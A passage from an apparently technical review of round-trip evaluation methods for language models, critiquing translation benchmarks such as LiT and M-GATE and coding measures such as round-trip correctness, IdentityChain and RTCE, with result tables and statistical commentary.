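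The paper's translation example seems to be based on a misreading of its own results. It gives 76.8 as the smaller evaluator's score and 78.2 as the larger one's, but both scores come from the smaller evaluator, for two different models under test. The correct comparison for Qwen-2.5-7B is 76.8 from the smaller evaluator against 90.0 from the larger one.

Over a single round trip, Qwen-2.5-72B averaged 99.1 with its own paragraphs and 90.0 with those from the weaker 7B model. This gap is strange, because a strong translator would not normally lose that much of a news paragraph in one trip. As evaluator, the 7B model may have written functions that were easy to break, or unclear instructions for the transformations. It could also have chosen harder languages, since the evaluator picks those too and French, German and Spanish are only the typical choice. The paper doesn't compare the two sets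 of originals, so we can't tell which of these happened.

There is also no test of whether Qwen models benefit from a Qwen evaluator. Both evaluators in the table belong to that family, as do five of the eight models in the main experiment. A model may be better at preserving text written in its own style. The results don't suggest a large advantage, since GPT-4o-mini won at translation and Qwen-2.5-72B came only fourth on the programming problems it had written. An evaluator from another developer would be a better check.

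### Fresh originals and data leakage

Hong and colleagues claim in their abstract that freshly generated originals eliminate benchmark leakage. Such originals rule out at least the simplest kind, in which a model has memorised the exact paragraph or program it has to restore.

The protection lasts only as long as the originals stay new. Every model in the main experiment worked from the same 20 originals, which makes the comparison fair but turns them into a small fixed benchmark. The paper prints two of them in full, and later models may train on those. A tester can generate new ones, but the evaluator experiment shows how much translation scores can change with a new set, so the tester would have to rerun the older models to make scores comparable.

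New text can also be very similar to old text. For programming, the model is instructed to write a problem in the style of LeetCode, at its highest difficulty. LeetCode's problems and many solutions to them are widely available online, so a model could easily produce a variation on a famous problem. The paper doesn't report any search for overlap. The two printed paragraphs, one on central banks and the other on healthcare, begin "In the ever-evolving landscape of" and "In the rapidly evolving landscape of". Such stock phrases are easy to predict, so a model can restore them even from a poor translation.

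Generated originals are also less realistic than the material people need to translate. Neither printed paragraph contains a date, an amount of money, a quotation or a person's name, all of which are common in news and can have serious consequences if mistranslated. A test without numbers can't show whether a model changes them. The WMT organisers used texts from news, social media, speech and literature, with about 32,000 words per language pair. Ten generated paragraphs of 400 words would total at most 4,000 words, and the central bank paragraph is well short of its requested length.

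A compromise would be to use real documents published after the models' training data ends. Evaluators would have less control over length and subject, and the documents would eventually leak into training data too. But the originals would contain the names, figures and awkward sentences that real users deal with, and no evaluator's habits would affect the result.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the tree experiments. The later round-trip tests by Skorobogat and colleagues and by Laban and colleagues use different designs. Repeating the work would be inexpensive because the code is public and ten trees take only 780 calls per model. The most useful additions would be originals from several unrelated evaluators and a count of outputs that failed to run.

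## How well do round trips measure translation ability?

A translation test is only useful if its scores agree with a bilingual reader's judgment of the translations. Hong and colleagues compared their tree test only with automatic measures, so their results don't show whether it meets that standard. The debate over round trips goes back to at least 2005, when Harold Somers published *Round-Trip Translation: What Is It Good For?*, whose answer Crone and colleagues sum up as "good for nothing".

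### The case against, and the first doubts about it

Somers used BLEU, which counts shared words and phrases, to measure how closely a system's output matched a human translation and how closely the round trip's result matched the original. The two scores correlated poorly, though they should have risen and fallen together if round trips measured translation quality. In 2006, van Zaanen and Zwarts tried to reduce the effect of a bad backward translation by using several systems for that step, but they still concluded that the method didn't work.

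Somers also objected to round trips in principle, because a poor translation can come back looking right (error masking) and a good one can come back garbled.

The systems of the time made masking easy. Many translated by looking up words and phrases in a table learned from existing translations, and they copied any word that wasn't in the table. Suppose such a system has no German entry for "plumber". It turns "The plumber resigned" into "Der plumber trat zurück". On the way back, "plumber" isn't in the German-to-English table either, so the system copies it again and returns "The plumber resigned", which matches the original exactly. A system with a larger vocabulary writes "Der Klempner trat zurück" and might return "The plumber stepped down", which gets a lower BLEU score even though the German is better.

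The use of BLEU may also have affected the result. According to Crone and colleagues, Somers recognised how heavily the experiment relied on word overlap and wanted to repeat it with human ratings. Aiken and Park did a version of this in 2010, asking people to rate both the one-way translations and the round-trip results. The two sets of ratings were significantly and positively correlated, so the round trip did provide information about the quality of the one-way translation, at least when people judged the results.

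### Better similarity measures

Moon, Cho and Park (2020), in *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, used embeddings instead of a person to score round trips. For the systems entered in the 2019 WMT competition in 15 translation directions, they used Google Translate to translate each system's output back into the source language. They then compared each system's round-trip score with human ratings of its forward translations. The table gives the average correlations.

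| Measure | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU against a human translation | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Round trip, scored by BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Round trip, scored by BLEU | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| YiSi-2 (no reference and no round trip) | 0.58 | 0.44 |

When round trips were scored with BLEU, the correlations with human judgments were negative from English into Czech, Chinese and Lithuanian, so the systems that people preferred tended to score lower. With BERTScore, the correlation was positive in all 15 directions, although it was only 0.07 for English into Chinese. Round-trip BERTScore also outperformed YiSi-2, the strongest earlier measure that needed no reference, but it did not match BLEU scored against a human translation.

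These figures describe whole systems, each averaged over many sentences. Round trips were much weaker at choosing the better of two translations of the same sentence. From English into German, BERTScore had a correlation of 0.95 across 22 systems, but on individual sentences it scored only 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. That means its choices matched people's about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

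This probably explains most of the gap between Moon and colleagues and Crone and colleagues, who worked on the same two languages and found correlations of 0.11 at best. Crone's team predicted ratings of single sentences rather than ranking systems. The backward leg adds its own errors to every sentence. If one translator does all the backward legs, many of those errors affect every system similarly and largely cancel when the systems' average scores are compared, but they can easily obscure how well a single sentence was translated.

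Even for whole systems, the high correlations depend on including some bad ones. When Moon and colleagues kept only the best few systems, the correlations generally fell towards zero or below. The correlations for BLEU with a human reference also weakened, but more steadily. The tree test's correlation with WMT similarly depended on including a weak system, Phi-3-Medium.

The choice of backward translator mattered less than one might expect. Moon and colleagues tried eight of them on the English–German systems, including four snapshots of one model at different stages of training. BERTScore's correlation ranged from 0.79, with the least trained snapshot, to 0.96, and BLEU's from 0.51 to 0.85.

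However, better translation systems did not always give higher correlations. Facebook's system, which had won the German–English contest that year, gave slightly lower correlations than Microsoft's online service, although the two were about equally good at translating. Moon's team suspected that systems trained on the contest's data were repairing mistakes. A forward system might reduce "Kim Jong Un" to "Kim", and a backward system trained on a lot of news might restore the full name. Oksanen's farm-manual experiment later found this kind of repair in a model trained on one manufacturer's manuals.

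### Was copying really to blame?

Skorobogat and colleagues attribute the early failures to copying. They write that modern neural systems lack this flaw, and cite Moon's paper and a 2023 paper by Zhuo and colleagues as confirmation that round trips now work. If copying had been the main problem, round-trip BLEU scores should have started to track human judgements once neural systems replaced the older ones. Moon and colleagues tested pre-neural systems from 2012 and neural systems from 2019, always using Google Translate for the backward translation. The table shows the correlations with human judgements.

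| Direction | BLEU, 2012 | BLEU, 2019 | BERTScore, 2012 | BERTScore, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 0.26 | −0.63 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| English–German | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| German–English | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

BLEU improved in one direction and got much worse in the other two. BERTScore did better than BLEU in all six comparisons, including the three with old systems that still copied. Small differences mean little, because each figure is based on 11 to 22 systems and the 2012 judges ranked translations while the 2019 judges rated them. But a bad similarity measure would explain the pattern at least as well as copying would.

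Copying hasn't disappeared either. It caused the false perfect scores that Crone and colleagues found in German output from 2020. Most of the copied sentences consisted of names of people, books or institutions, and it isn't obvious that "University of California" should become "Universität von Kalifornien". The human raters disagreed about these sentences, giving them scores across the whole scale.

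### Lost in Translation

In April 2026, Skorobogat and colleagues extended round-trip testing from dedicated translation systems to general language models with a benchmark called Lost in Translation (LiT). Of its 200 English texts, a fifth are academic abstracts, a fifth are informal writing full of slang and idiom, and the rest test meaning beyond the literal words, such as politeness, implication and what a pronoun refers to.

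Each of the eight chains takes a text through four languages in a row and then back to English, so a model translates five times. Grok 4.1 Fast judges only the final English, and a text passes with an MQM score of at least 80. The table shows the pass rates, in percent, for three of the strongest of the 22 models and settings tested. "Resources" refers to how much text in those languages is available for training.

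| Chain | Resources | Gemini-3-Flash | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Russian | High | 95.0 | 90.5 | 91.0 |
| Romanian, Hungarian, German, Polish | High | 98.0 | 90.5 | 92.0 |
| Bulgarian, Greek, Turkish, Persian | High | 98.0 | 86.0 | 85.5 |
| Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese, Tagalog | Medium | 93.0 | 92.5 | 82.0 |
| Hindi, Tamil, Bengali, Punjabi | Medium | 95.5 | 90.0 | 77.0 |
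| Icelandic, Swedish, Finnish, Lithuanian | Medium | 95.5 | 61.5 | 87.0 |
| Swahili, Arabic, Hausa, Amharic | Low | 78.5 | 60.0 | 41.0 |
| Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish, Guarani | Low | 40.0 | 4.0 | 15.0 |

Gemini-3-Flash averages 97.0% on the high-resource chains and 59.2% on the low-resource ones. The next-best model on the low-resource chains, Gemma-4-31B, averages 32.0%, and more than half of the 22 models pass less than 3% of the time. Many of these models perform almost the same in German or Japanese.

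The chains are a harsh test, but they make it hard to tell which language caused a failure. Gemma does well through Thai and Tamil, then loses more than a third of its texts in the northern European languages. Icelandic, Lithuanian or both might be the cause. A single language that a model can't handle is enough to fail the whole chain, even if the model translates the other three well. Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing languages separately in future. Some of the drop also comes from errors adding up over several steps. If each of five steps had an independent 83% chance of preserving a text, only about 40% of texts would pass.

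Informal text was the hardest kind, with an average pass rate of 30.8%, compared with 61.5% for texts that test basic truth and logical consequence. Gemini passed 80.3% of the informal texts, and no other model passed more than 57%. It seems right that informal text was hardest, since literal translation is least likely to work for slang, and smaller languages probably have the least training data for it.

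The tables in Skorobogat and colleagues' paper don't support its conclusion that reasoning, or working through a problem step by step before answering, often hurts translation, "especially on informal text". Of the seven models tested both with and without reasoning, five scored 6 to 17 points higher with it and two barely changed. On informal text alone, four did worse with reasoning and three did better, but the two largest changes were gains of 13 points for GLM-5 and 15 for Kimi-K2. Kimi-K2's gain may have other causes, because its reasoning version came out later. *M-GATE*, the other large round-trip benchmark of 2026, made 27 comparisons with and without reasoning and found that reasoning improved translation in all of them.

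### The correlation of 0.94

As evidence that LiT measures something people care about, Skorobogat and colleagues compare it with LMArena, a site where users put questions to two models and vote for the better answer. LiT's rank correlation with LMArena is 0.94, compared with −0.09 for a popular multilingual benchmark of mathematics problems and −0.26 for another that tests regional knowledge.

The 0.94 correlation comes from six configurations: Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B, each with and without reasoning. The two rankings are identical except that one pair of neighbours is swapped. Only 6 of the 720 possible orderings agree that well or better, which gives the reported p-value of 0.008. But that calculation treats the six configurations as unrelated, and they form three related pairs. Even if they were unrelated, a rough 95% interval for the correlation would run from 0.56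 to 0.99. The same interval for the mathematics benchmark would run from about −0.84 to 0.78, which is too wide to show that the benchmark is unrelated to users' preferences.

The correlation also comes from round trips through a single language, not from the benchmark's four-language chains. Texts went from English into Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian or Spanish and straight back. The result therefore doesn't show whether the chains rank models correctly, and it doesn't cover Hausa or Quechua, where LiT's most dramatic findings are.

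The correlation is more credible because all six configurations are strong. Skorobogat and colleagues chose them that way so that model size wouldn't create the correlation, and it doesn't depend on a weaker model like Phi-3-Medium. Well into the paper, they also fairly describe the figures as offered "for directional contrast" and not as tests in their own right. But the abstract overstates the result when it says the benchmark correlates "almost perfectly" with user ratings.

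LMArena's voters judge chat answers rather than translations from LiT. Someone who asks for a recipe in Korean may prefer one model because its recipe is better. The comparison is still relevant, because a model that people like in Korean probably writes decent Korean.

### The reply to Somers

To address the old objection, Skorobogat and colleagues built a second set of 60 sentences designed to cause the classic problems and sent each through the same eight chains, for 480 samples. The set has 12 sentences of each of five kinds: idioms; words with several meanings; sudden changes of register (level of formality); physical words used for abstract things, as in "a heavy decision"; and garden-path sentences, which mislead the reader about their grammar until late in the sentence. The average pass rate was 41.3%, compared with 52.6% on the main benchmark. Idioms had the lowest pass rate, at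 35.3%, and physical words used for abstract things had the highest, at 54.8%.

The models ranked in nearly the same order as on the main benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Skorobogat and colleagues argue from this, and from reading some of the outputs, that the classical criticism largely doesn't apply to language models. They say that when an intermediate translation is awkward or too literal, a strong model often carries the awkwardness into the next language because it is instructed to translate faithfully. It therefore passes on errors that an older system might have smoothed over.

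This could well be true of some models some of the time, but the evidence is thin. The paper doesn't report how often models preserved awkward phrasing rather than fixing it. The prompt asks the model to keep the meaning, tone and register the same, but it also asks for "natural, idiomatic" language and tells the model to avoid word-for-word translation. A model trying to write naturally has good reason to tidy up a clumsy Finnish sentence.

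Awkwardness preserved through the round trip would hardly affect the pass rate, because slight awkwardness loses a text only one point, and a text could contain 20 such faults and still pass. The most worrying case is an intermediate translation with an error in meaning that is corrected on the way back, like the missing half of Kim Jong Un's name.

The agreement between the two sets of scores can't show whether models are masking errors, because both sets come from the same procedure. The same models translate texts through the same chains, and nobody reads anything but the English at either end. A model that wrote broken Hausa but was very good at guessing what it was meant to say would do equally well on the main benchmark and the 480 samples, so the correlation would still be high. A high correlation means that the two sets of sentences rank models similarly. To find masked errors, someone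 who reads Hausa would have to check the Hausa translations.

The low scores are more reliable, because masking can only hide errors. Masking can't explain why Gemma-4-31B had a pass rate of only 4% through Quechua and Guarani.

### How M-GATE differs

The translation company RWS published *M-GATE* in August 2026. It has a model translate 100 English items, typically about 12 words long, into each of 29 languages and directly back to English. The same model translates in both directions, in separate requests. This puts less strain on the model than a long chain would, but each score reflects only one language. *M-GATE* tested 53 models in 82 configurations.

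On the harder half of the items, the average model scored 0.88 for German, 0.30 for Quechua and 0.31 for Guarani, on a scale from 0 to 1. So both of the rare languages in LiT's South American chain are very difficult for models even on their own. Across the 29 languages, the average score correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages used here as a stand-in for training data. Models scored about 0.74 for Maltese, far higher than its tiny share would predict, perhaps because the European Union pays for so much professional translation into it.

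Low-resource languages are also catching up. Their average scores rose from 0.33 for the oldest models tested (from 2024) to 0.51 for the newest, and the best reached about 0.74.

The judging is also different. For nearly every sentence, the developers wrote down in advance what the round trip must preserve. In one sample sentence from *M-GATE*, the speaker denies calling a man a liar but adds that his figures don't agree with the documents, and the unspoken accusation has to come through. Three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then score each result from 1 to 5 against this description, and the benchmark uses the average score. A plain rewording, such as "raining heavily" for "raining cats and dogs", gets full marks.

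That rule may partly explain why the two benchmarks disagree about idioms, which LiT found so hard. When the RWS team tried 133 candidate sentences on strong models to find harder ones, idioms survived almost unchanged, as did numbers, dates and hypothetical statements. The models instead lost information about who did what. When a passage mentioned two women and its pronouns could be resolved only by common sense, a model would turn "she dismissed his concerns" into "the concerns were dismissed". The team added 22 sentences of this sort.

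The benchmarks also differ in how they treat garden-path sentences. *M-GATE* excludes them on the grounds that a translation has to resolve the ambiguity, so every model would score badly and the results wouldn't separate the models. But these sentences did separate the models in LiT's robustness test, where pass rates ranged from 6% to 77%. This may be because the benchmarks define success differently. Grok was checking whether the meaning survived the round trip, and a sentence can keep its meaning even if it no longer misleads the reader.

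### Did the human checks look at the translations?

*M-GATE* has the more careful human validation. Three professional linguists, all native English speakers, scored 300 round trips through 12 languages without seeing the judges' scores or each other's. The linguists' average scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the average scores of the three judges. The correlation was almost the same for high-, medium- and low-resource languages (0.80, 0.77 and 0.78). The judges agreed with each other more than the linguists did, and scored 0.21 points lower on average.

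The judges come from companies whose models are also in the test, so the developers checked for favouritism. Judges gave models from their own company an extra 0.025 points out of 5, far too little to matter when the best and worst models are more than 1.5 points apart.

The correlation of 0.78 may somewhat overstate how well the judges perform. The 300 round trips were spread evenly over the range of scores, which probably makes a high correlation easier to get than in normal use, although the RWS team calls it a more stringent test. Most real round trips score near the top, and two sets of marks correlate less well when they vary little.

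The bigger limitation is that the linguists saw only English. They had the original, the returned sentence and the description of what should survive, but not the translation in between. This was deliberate, because the aim was to check the judges, which also see only English. The check shows that the models can compare the English sentences, but not whether the Khmer or Tigrinya translations were any good. The paper acknowledges that errors made in translating out of English and back can cancel out.

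The benchmark does have a second task that tests knowledge of the languages themselves, by asking models to spot grammatical errors in sentences written by linguists. Ability on the two tasks is only moderately correlated (0.56). OpenAI's GPT-5 family is among the best at translating but weak at finding errors, while the reverse is true of Mistral's models. The sentences were chosen to fool models, so a low score doesn't mean that a model can't handle ordinary grammar. This task doesn't check the intermediate translations either, because a model that can spot errors in someone else's Finnish may still make errors when writing its own.

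The best direct evidence that round trips track the quality of the forward translation therefore still comes from Moon's experiment, which tested systems built in 2019. It also used the same backward translator for every system. In both 2026 benchmarks, each model translates its own output back, so a model may score higher because it can interpret its own mistakes. The 2026 study of Pali scriptures did compare back-translation with a panel's judgments of the translations themselves, and found that it added very little to a risk score calculated without it.

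Closing the gap would take little extra work. The RWS team has kept every intermediate, already has human marks for 300 of the round trips, and employed three linguists in each language to write the grammar sentences. If those linguists rated the 300 intermediates, the team could measure how often a bad translation comes back as good English, and whether that happens more with some models than others.

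## How well do round trips measure coding ability?

Programming benchmarks usually include tests that check whether a program works, so researchers can compare round-trip scores with a direct measure of ability. Hong and colleagues did not make this comparison for the tree test's programming scores, but Allamanis and colleagues did when they introduced round-trip correctness, in which a model describes code in English and then rebuilds it from its own description.

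### From code to words and back

The model first sees the code along with some of the surrounding file, and describes it. The tester then deletes the code, leaves the description in its place as a "TODO" comment, and asks the model to fill the gap. The project's tests then decide whether the result passes. The true score is an average over all the descriptions and programs the model might write:

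RTC(x) = E_{y ~ f(x)} [ E_{x̂ ~ g(y)} [ sim(x, x̂) ] ]

Here E means the expected value (the long-run average), y ~ f(x) is a description drawn at random from those the model might write, and x̂ ~ g(y) is a program it might write from that description. Testers can't calculate the expected value exactly, so they average over samples, by default three descriptions with one program from each.

One example uses a Python function that skips items it has seen recently. The function keeps a window of the last n items and a count for each. When the window is full, the code under test lowers the count of the oldest item. Gemini Pro described this code three times. The first description left out the condition that the window must be full, and the third was wrong. Only the second led to a program that passed, so the score was 1/3. That program removed the oldest item from the window, whereas the original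 only read it, but the function still behaved correctly because the window drops its oldest item anyway when a new one arrives.

Descriptions can be at most 128 characters long, or about 20 words. This forces the model to summarise and stops wordy models from gaining an advantage. It also means that some failures may come from the limit, because 20 words can't always hold every condition in a long piece of code. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026), in which one model describes a source file and another rebuilds it, measures compactness as a separate score:

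density = tokens in the description / tokens in the code

A tester can then see whether a model rebuilt more of the code simply because its description was longer.

### Agreement with ordinary benchmarks

In HumanEval, a model normally writes a function from an English description. A model's pass@1 is the share of problems it solves on the first attempt. For the round trip, Allamanis and colleagues removed the English description and had each model describe the benchmark's own solution. They did the same with the data science problems in ARCADE. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

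| Model | HumanEval, pass@1 | HumanEval, round trip | ARCADE, pass@1 | ARCADE, round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 75.6 | 40.2 | 24.8 | 15.1 |
| Gemini v1 Pro | 63.4 | 34.8 | 18.3 | 11.1 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 46.3 | 31.7 | 25.4 | 12.1 |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4 | 18.9 | 14.4 | 7.7 |
| PaLM 2-S* | 37.6 | 18.3 | 15.3 | 6.5 |
| PaLM 2-S+ | 29.3 | 10.6 | 8.2 | 3.5 |
| PaLM 2-S | 19.5 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 2.7 |

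The ordinary score and the round-trip score have a Pearson correlation of 0.96 on both HumanEval and ARCADE. Allamanis and colleagues report Spearman correlations of 0.90 for HumanEval and 0.81 for ARCADE, but the scores in their table give 0.96 and 0.93, so the rankings agree slightly better than reported. The published figures match Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, which usually gives lower values.

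With seven models, a correlation of 0.96 has a rough 95% interval of 0.75 to 0.99. The scores are spread fairly evenly over a wide range, so the correlation doesn't depend on a single bad model, as the tree test's correlations with WMT do. Model size doesn't fully explain it either, because the three PaLM 2 models have the same number of parameters and both methods rank them in the same order.

The round-trip scores are much lower than the ordinary ones. DeepSeekCoder-33B solves 75.6% of HumanEval normally but only 40.2% after a round trip. HumanEval's descriptions include examples of inputs and outputs, which the models' own short descriptions may lack. Describing the code also introduces errors. A round-trip score can help rank models, but it doesn't estimate how often a model will correctly carry out a programmer's request.

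### Forward lift

A model can sometimes rebuild the code without a useful description, because the surrounding file makes the missing part obvious. To measure this, Allamanis and colleagues replace the description with an uninformative comment, "TODO: Implement." They call the difference in score the forward lift:

L(x) = RTC(x) − E_{x̂ ~ g(ε)} [ sim(x, x̂) ]

Here ε is the uninformative comment. The table gives the HumanEval results. Subtracting the published lift from the round-trip score gives the middle column.

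| Model | With its own description | With the uninformative comment | Forward lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 40.2 | 9.8 | 30.4 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 31.7 | 11.0 | 20.7 |
| Gemini v1 Pro | 34.8 | 15.2 | 19.6 |
| PaLM 2-S* | 18.3 | 8.5 | 9.8 |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 18.9 | 15.2 | 3.7 |
| PaLM 2-S+ | 10.6 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| PaLM 2-S | 8.3 | 8.5 | −0.2 |

DeepSeekCoder-33B scored 9.8% with an empty comment and 40.2% with its own descriptions, a lift of 30.4 points. PaLM 2-S had a lift of −0.2, which is effectively zero, since round-trip scores had a standard deviation of 1.11 points when Allamanis and colleagues repeated the HumanEval experiment ten times. A clearly negative lift would suggest that the descriptions were misleading.

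The two Gemini models show why lift is useful. Both solve 15.2% of the problems without a description. This baseline, which doesn't depend on what the model wrote in the forward leg, makes up four-fifths of Gemini Nano 2's round-trip score but less than half of Gemini v1 Pro's.

A large lift means the descriptions contained information the model could use. A small lift is harder to interpret, because the descriptions might be poor, the code might be easy to guess, or the model might be unable to follow a good description. Across the seven models, lift correlates at 0.95 with pass@1, which doesn't involve describing code. Models that write code well may also describe it well, but lift probably also depends heavily on the backward task, writing code from the description. Allamanis and colleagues call lift a weak measure of the forward task, describing the code.

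Having a different model or a person do the backward leg isolates the forward leg better. In *InverseCoder*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) had two small models describe solutions from MBPP+, a set of basic Python problems with extra tests. GPT-4 then wrote code from the descriptions, and people did the same for 30 of them.

| Task | WizardCoder-CL-7B | WizardCoder-DS-6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes code from the benchmark's description | 62.4 | 70.2 |
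| Model describes code, GPT-4 rebuilds it | 74.3 | 79.0 |
| Model describes code, people rebuild it | 86.7 | 80.0 |

GPT-4, a stronger coding model, could regenerate the code from most of the descriptions, so the models that wrote them were probably better at describing code than at writing it. However, GPT-4 could have filled gaps in a poor description by guessing what a common exercise required. Wu and colleagues also left out problems for which GPT-4 produced no code that ran, which may have raised the scores. *SONAR* (2026) applies a similar idea to documentation, using regenerated code to assess summaries when there are no human ones for comparison.

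### Real projects and real edits

To test code that no benchmark covers, Allamanis and colleagues sampled pieces of 32 to 384 characters from 77 open-source Python projects. They discarded about 40% of the pieces because deleting them did not change the test results. They then dropped the projects with fewer than 80 usable pieces, leaving 5,961 pieces from 58 projects.

Scores for Gemini Nano 2 and Gemini Pro varied widely from project to project. Both did very well on TheAlgorithms, a collection of textbook algorithms, and worst on jedi, a tool that analyses Python code. The two models' scores across projects had a correlation of 0.75, so projects that were hard for one were usually hard for the other. A programmer choosing a model for an unusual codebase could learn more from a round-trip test on that codebase than from HumanEval, whose problems are more like those in TheAlgorithms.

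The average lift was also higher than on HumanEval, at 7.0 points for Nano 2 and 21.5 for Pro. Allamanis and colleagues suggest that HumanEval's function names, such as `is_palindrome`, reveal much of what the code should do, so a description adds less.

One editing test used 1,000 changes that programmers had made in response to review comments. Gemini Pro reproduced 12.9% of the edits exactly from its own descriptions, and Gemini Nano 2 reproduced 5.2%. When the description was just "Edit.", both fell to about 0.5%. Their BLEU scores were close, at 73.7 for Pro and 72.3 for Nano 2, because most of the code stays the same in an edit, so even a model that changed nothing would score well.

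The reviewers' comments are a poor standard for judging descriptions. In one case, the reviewer asked the programmer to check whether a program had finished, but the edit replaced "localhost" with "127.0.0.1". All three of Gemini Pro's descriptions mentioned the replacement, and the model reproduced the exact edit from each, yet they scored about 2 out of 100 on BLEU against the comment. Still, both models reproduced the exact edit more often from the reviewers' comments than from their own descriptions (19.4% for Pro and 11.7% for Nano 2). Some comments may spell out the wanted code, and unlike the descriptions, they weren't limited to 128 characters.

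### IdentityChain

Allamanis and colleagues start from code that works. Min, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Accuracy*, start from a written specification and have the model write the first program itself. Their method, IdentityChain, then alternates between the two forms:

specification₀ → program₀ → specification₁ → program₁ → … → program₅

A model is self-consistent on a problem if every program in the chain behaves like the one before it. It is strongly self-consistent if program₀ is also correct. The chain fails at the first mismatch, whereas the tree test compares only the two ends of a path.

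After the first program, Min and colleagues replace the function's name with "func" so that the model can't guess the task from a name like `has_close_elements`. They also have most models always choose the most probable next token. If a program or specification then comes back unchanged, the rest of the chain will repeat, so the tester can stop early.

The table gives results for seven of the models on HumanEvalPlus, a version of HumanEval with more tests. All figures are percentages of problems.

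| Model | First program correct | Consistent over one round trip | Consistent over five | Correct and consistent over five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 81.0 | 81.0 | 68.1 | 59.5 |
| GPT-4 | 74.8 | 84.0 | 76.1 | 63.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.8 | 56.4 | 50.3 | 40.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 54.6 | 44.2 | 27.6 | 20.2 |
| Code Llama 13B | 35.6 | 17.8 | 14.1 | 9.8 |
| Code Llama-Instruct 13B | 30.7 | 40.5 | 33.1 | 17.8 |
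| StarChat-Beta 15B | 25.2 | 19.6 | 11.0 | 5.5 |

Subtracting the last column from the one before it gives the share of problems on which a model was consistently wrong, which is 12.3% for GPT-4. Its first program was wrong on 25.2% of the problems, so about half of its wrong programs kept the same behaviour through five round trips, compared with 85% of its correct ones. Consistency is therefore some evidence that a program is right, but a tester who relied on it would accept many wrong ones.

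Min and colleagues conclude that self-consistency is different from accuracy. GPT-4-Turbo is more accurate than GPT-4 but less consistent. Code Llama 13B is slightly more accurate than its Instruct version but less than half as consistent over five round trips. Allamanis and colleagues reply that their own round-trip scores correlate strongly with accuracy.

A round-trip score can separate strong models from weak ones, but it is much less reliable for choosing between models of similar accuracy. Across all 13 models in the full IdentityChain table, the correlation between accuracy and consistency over five round trips is 0.92. Among the nine open models, whose accuracy ranges only from 11.0% to 35.6%, the correlation falls to 0.51.

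Unlike the translation benchmarks, IdentityChain also includes a human check of the intermediate texts. For 163 problems, people judged whether GPT-3.5's description matched the program. *Beyond Accuracy* reports a correlation of 0.46 between these judgements and the share of tests on which the original and rebuilt programs gave the same output. The correlation was 0.29 for exact match and 0.18 for CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU adapted to code. Running the programs was clearly the best method, but it left most of the variation in the human judgements unexplained.

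This is partly because errors can cancel. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025), a paper on computer chip design, gives the example of a model that describes a multiplier as an adder and then writes a multiplier when asked for an adder. The paper's theorem that a matching round trip guarantees both steps are correct holds only under idealised conditions. The human judges were also strict, and marked a correct description wrong if it contained a faulty example.

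The failures can help developers. Models often ignored data types, described what a program does when a condition is true but not when it is false, or gave examples with the wrong output. Most inconsistencies appeared within the first three of five round trips, so the last two added little.

Wu and colleagues use a similar measure with a single round trip. They check whether

M(M⁻¹(M(x))) = M(x)

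where M writes code from a problem, M⁻¹ describes the code, and the equals sign means that both programs behave the same. They had a model write new descriptions of existing code, then trained its base model on these descriptions together with the original training data. On MBPP+, the share of problems with consistent programs rose from 65.6% to 73.5% for the model based on Code Llama, but accuracy rose only from 59.3% to 60.1%. The model became much better at understanding its own descriptions, and only slightly better at solving the problems.

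### Exact recovery

*Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026) presents RoundTripCodeEval (RTCE), a benchmark that doesn't use descriptions. Models must compress and decompress text by working through an algorithm without running any code. Their answers must match the correct ones, not just mean the same thing.

The benchmark uses four compression algorithms. Run-length encoding stores each character with the number of times it repeats. LZW replaces repeated strings with numbers from a growing dictionary, arithmetic coding represents the whole text as a single number between 0 and 1, and Huffman coding gives common characters shorter codes. Each algorithm has four tasks, in which the model has to compress or decompress a text given the code for either the encoder or the decoder. When it gets the code for the opposite operation, it has to work out the inverse itself.

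Maveli and colleagues tested 15 open models with 1 to 33 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of inputs on which the best of them, QwQ-32B, got at least one of five attempts right.

| Task | Code supplied | Run-length | LZW | Arithmetic | Huffman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compress | Encoder | 57.6 | 18.0 | 27.6 | 0.0 |
| Compress | Decoder | 66.8 | 18.7 | 41.6 | 0.0 |
| Decompress | Decoder | 53.2 | 12.6 | 2.3 | 7.9 |
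| Decompress | Encoder | 61.2 | 15.4 | 2.9 | 11.1 |

Only one of the 15 models compressed a text correctly with Huffman coding, and it did so only once. Models with fewer than 4 billion parameters failed at almost everything. The tested models are far weaker than the best systems of late 2026, so the results don't show what AI can do now.

Surprisingly, QwQ-32B never did worse when it received the code for the opposite operation, and usually did better. Maveli and colleagues suggest that for run-length and arithmetic coding, inverting the decoder is easier than simulating the encoder. Alternatively, the model may have recognised these textbook algorithms and relied on what it already knew. In that case, the task wouldn't measure the ability to invert unfamiliar code.

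The steep drop for arithmetic coding, from 27.6% to 2.3%, may come partly from the scoring. A compressed number counts as correct if it is within about 0.001 of the right answer, and the first few characters of a text largely determine the number's first three digits, whereas decompression must recover every character. An ordinary floating-point number also has only about 16 digits, too few to identify most texts of several hundred characters, so some decompression tasks may be impossible unless the benchmark stores more digits.

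Maveli and colleagues write that models often pass the forward and backward tasks separately but fail the combined round trip. But their main results give a separate score for each task, and the model always starts from a correct input instead of its own earlier output. If a model compresses 57.6% of texts correctly and decompresses 53.2% correctly, it could do both correctly for anywhere from 10.8% to 53.2% of them. Scoring complete round trips would show whether models often fail them despite passing each task separately.

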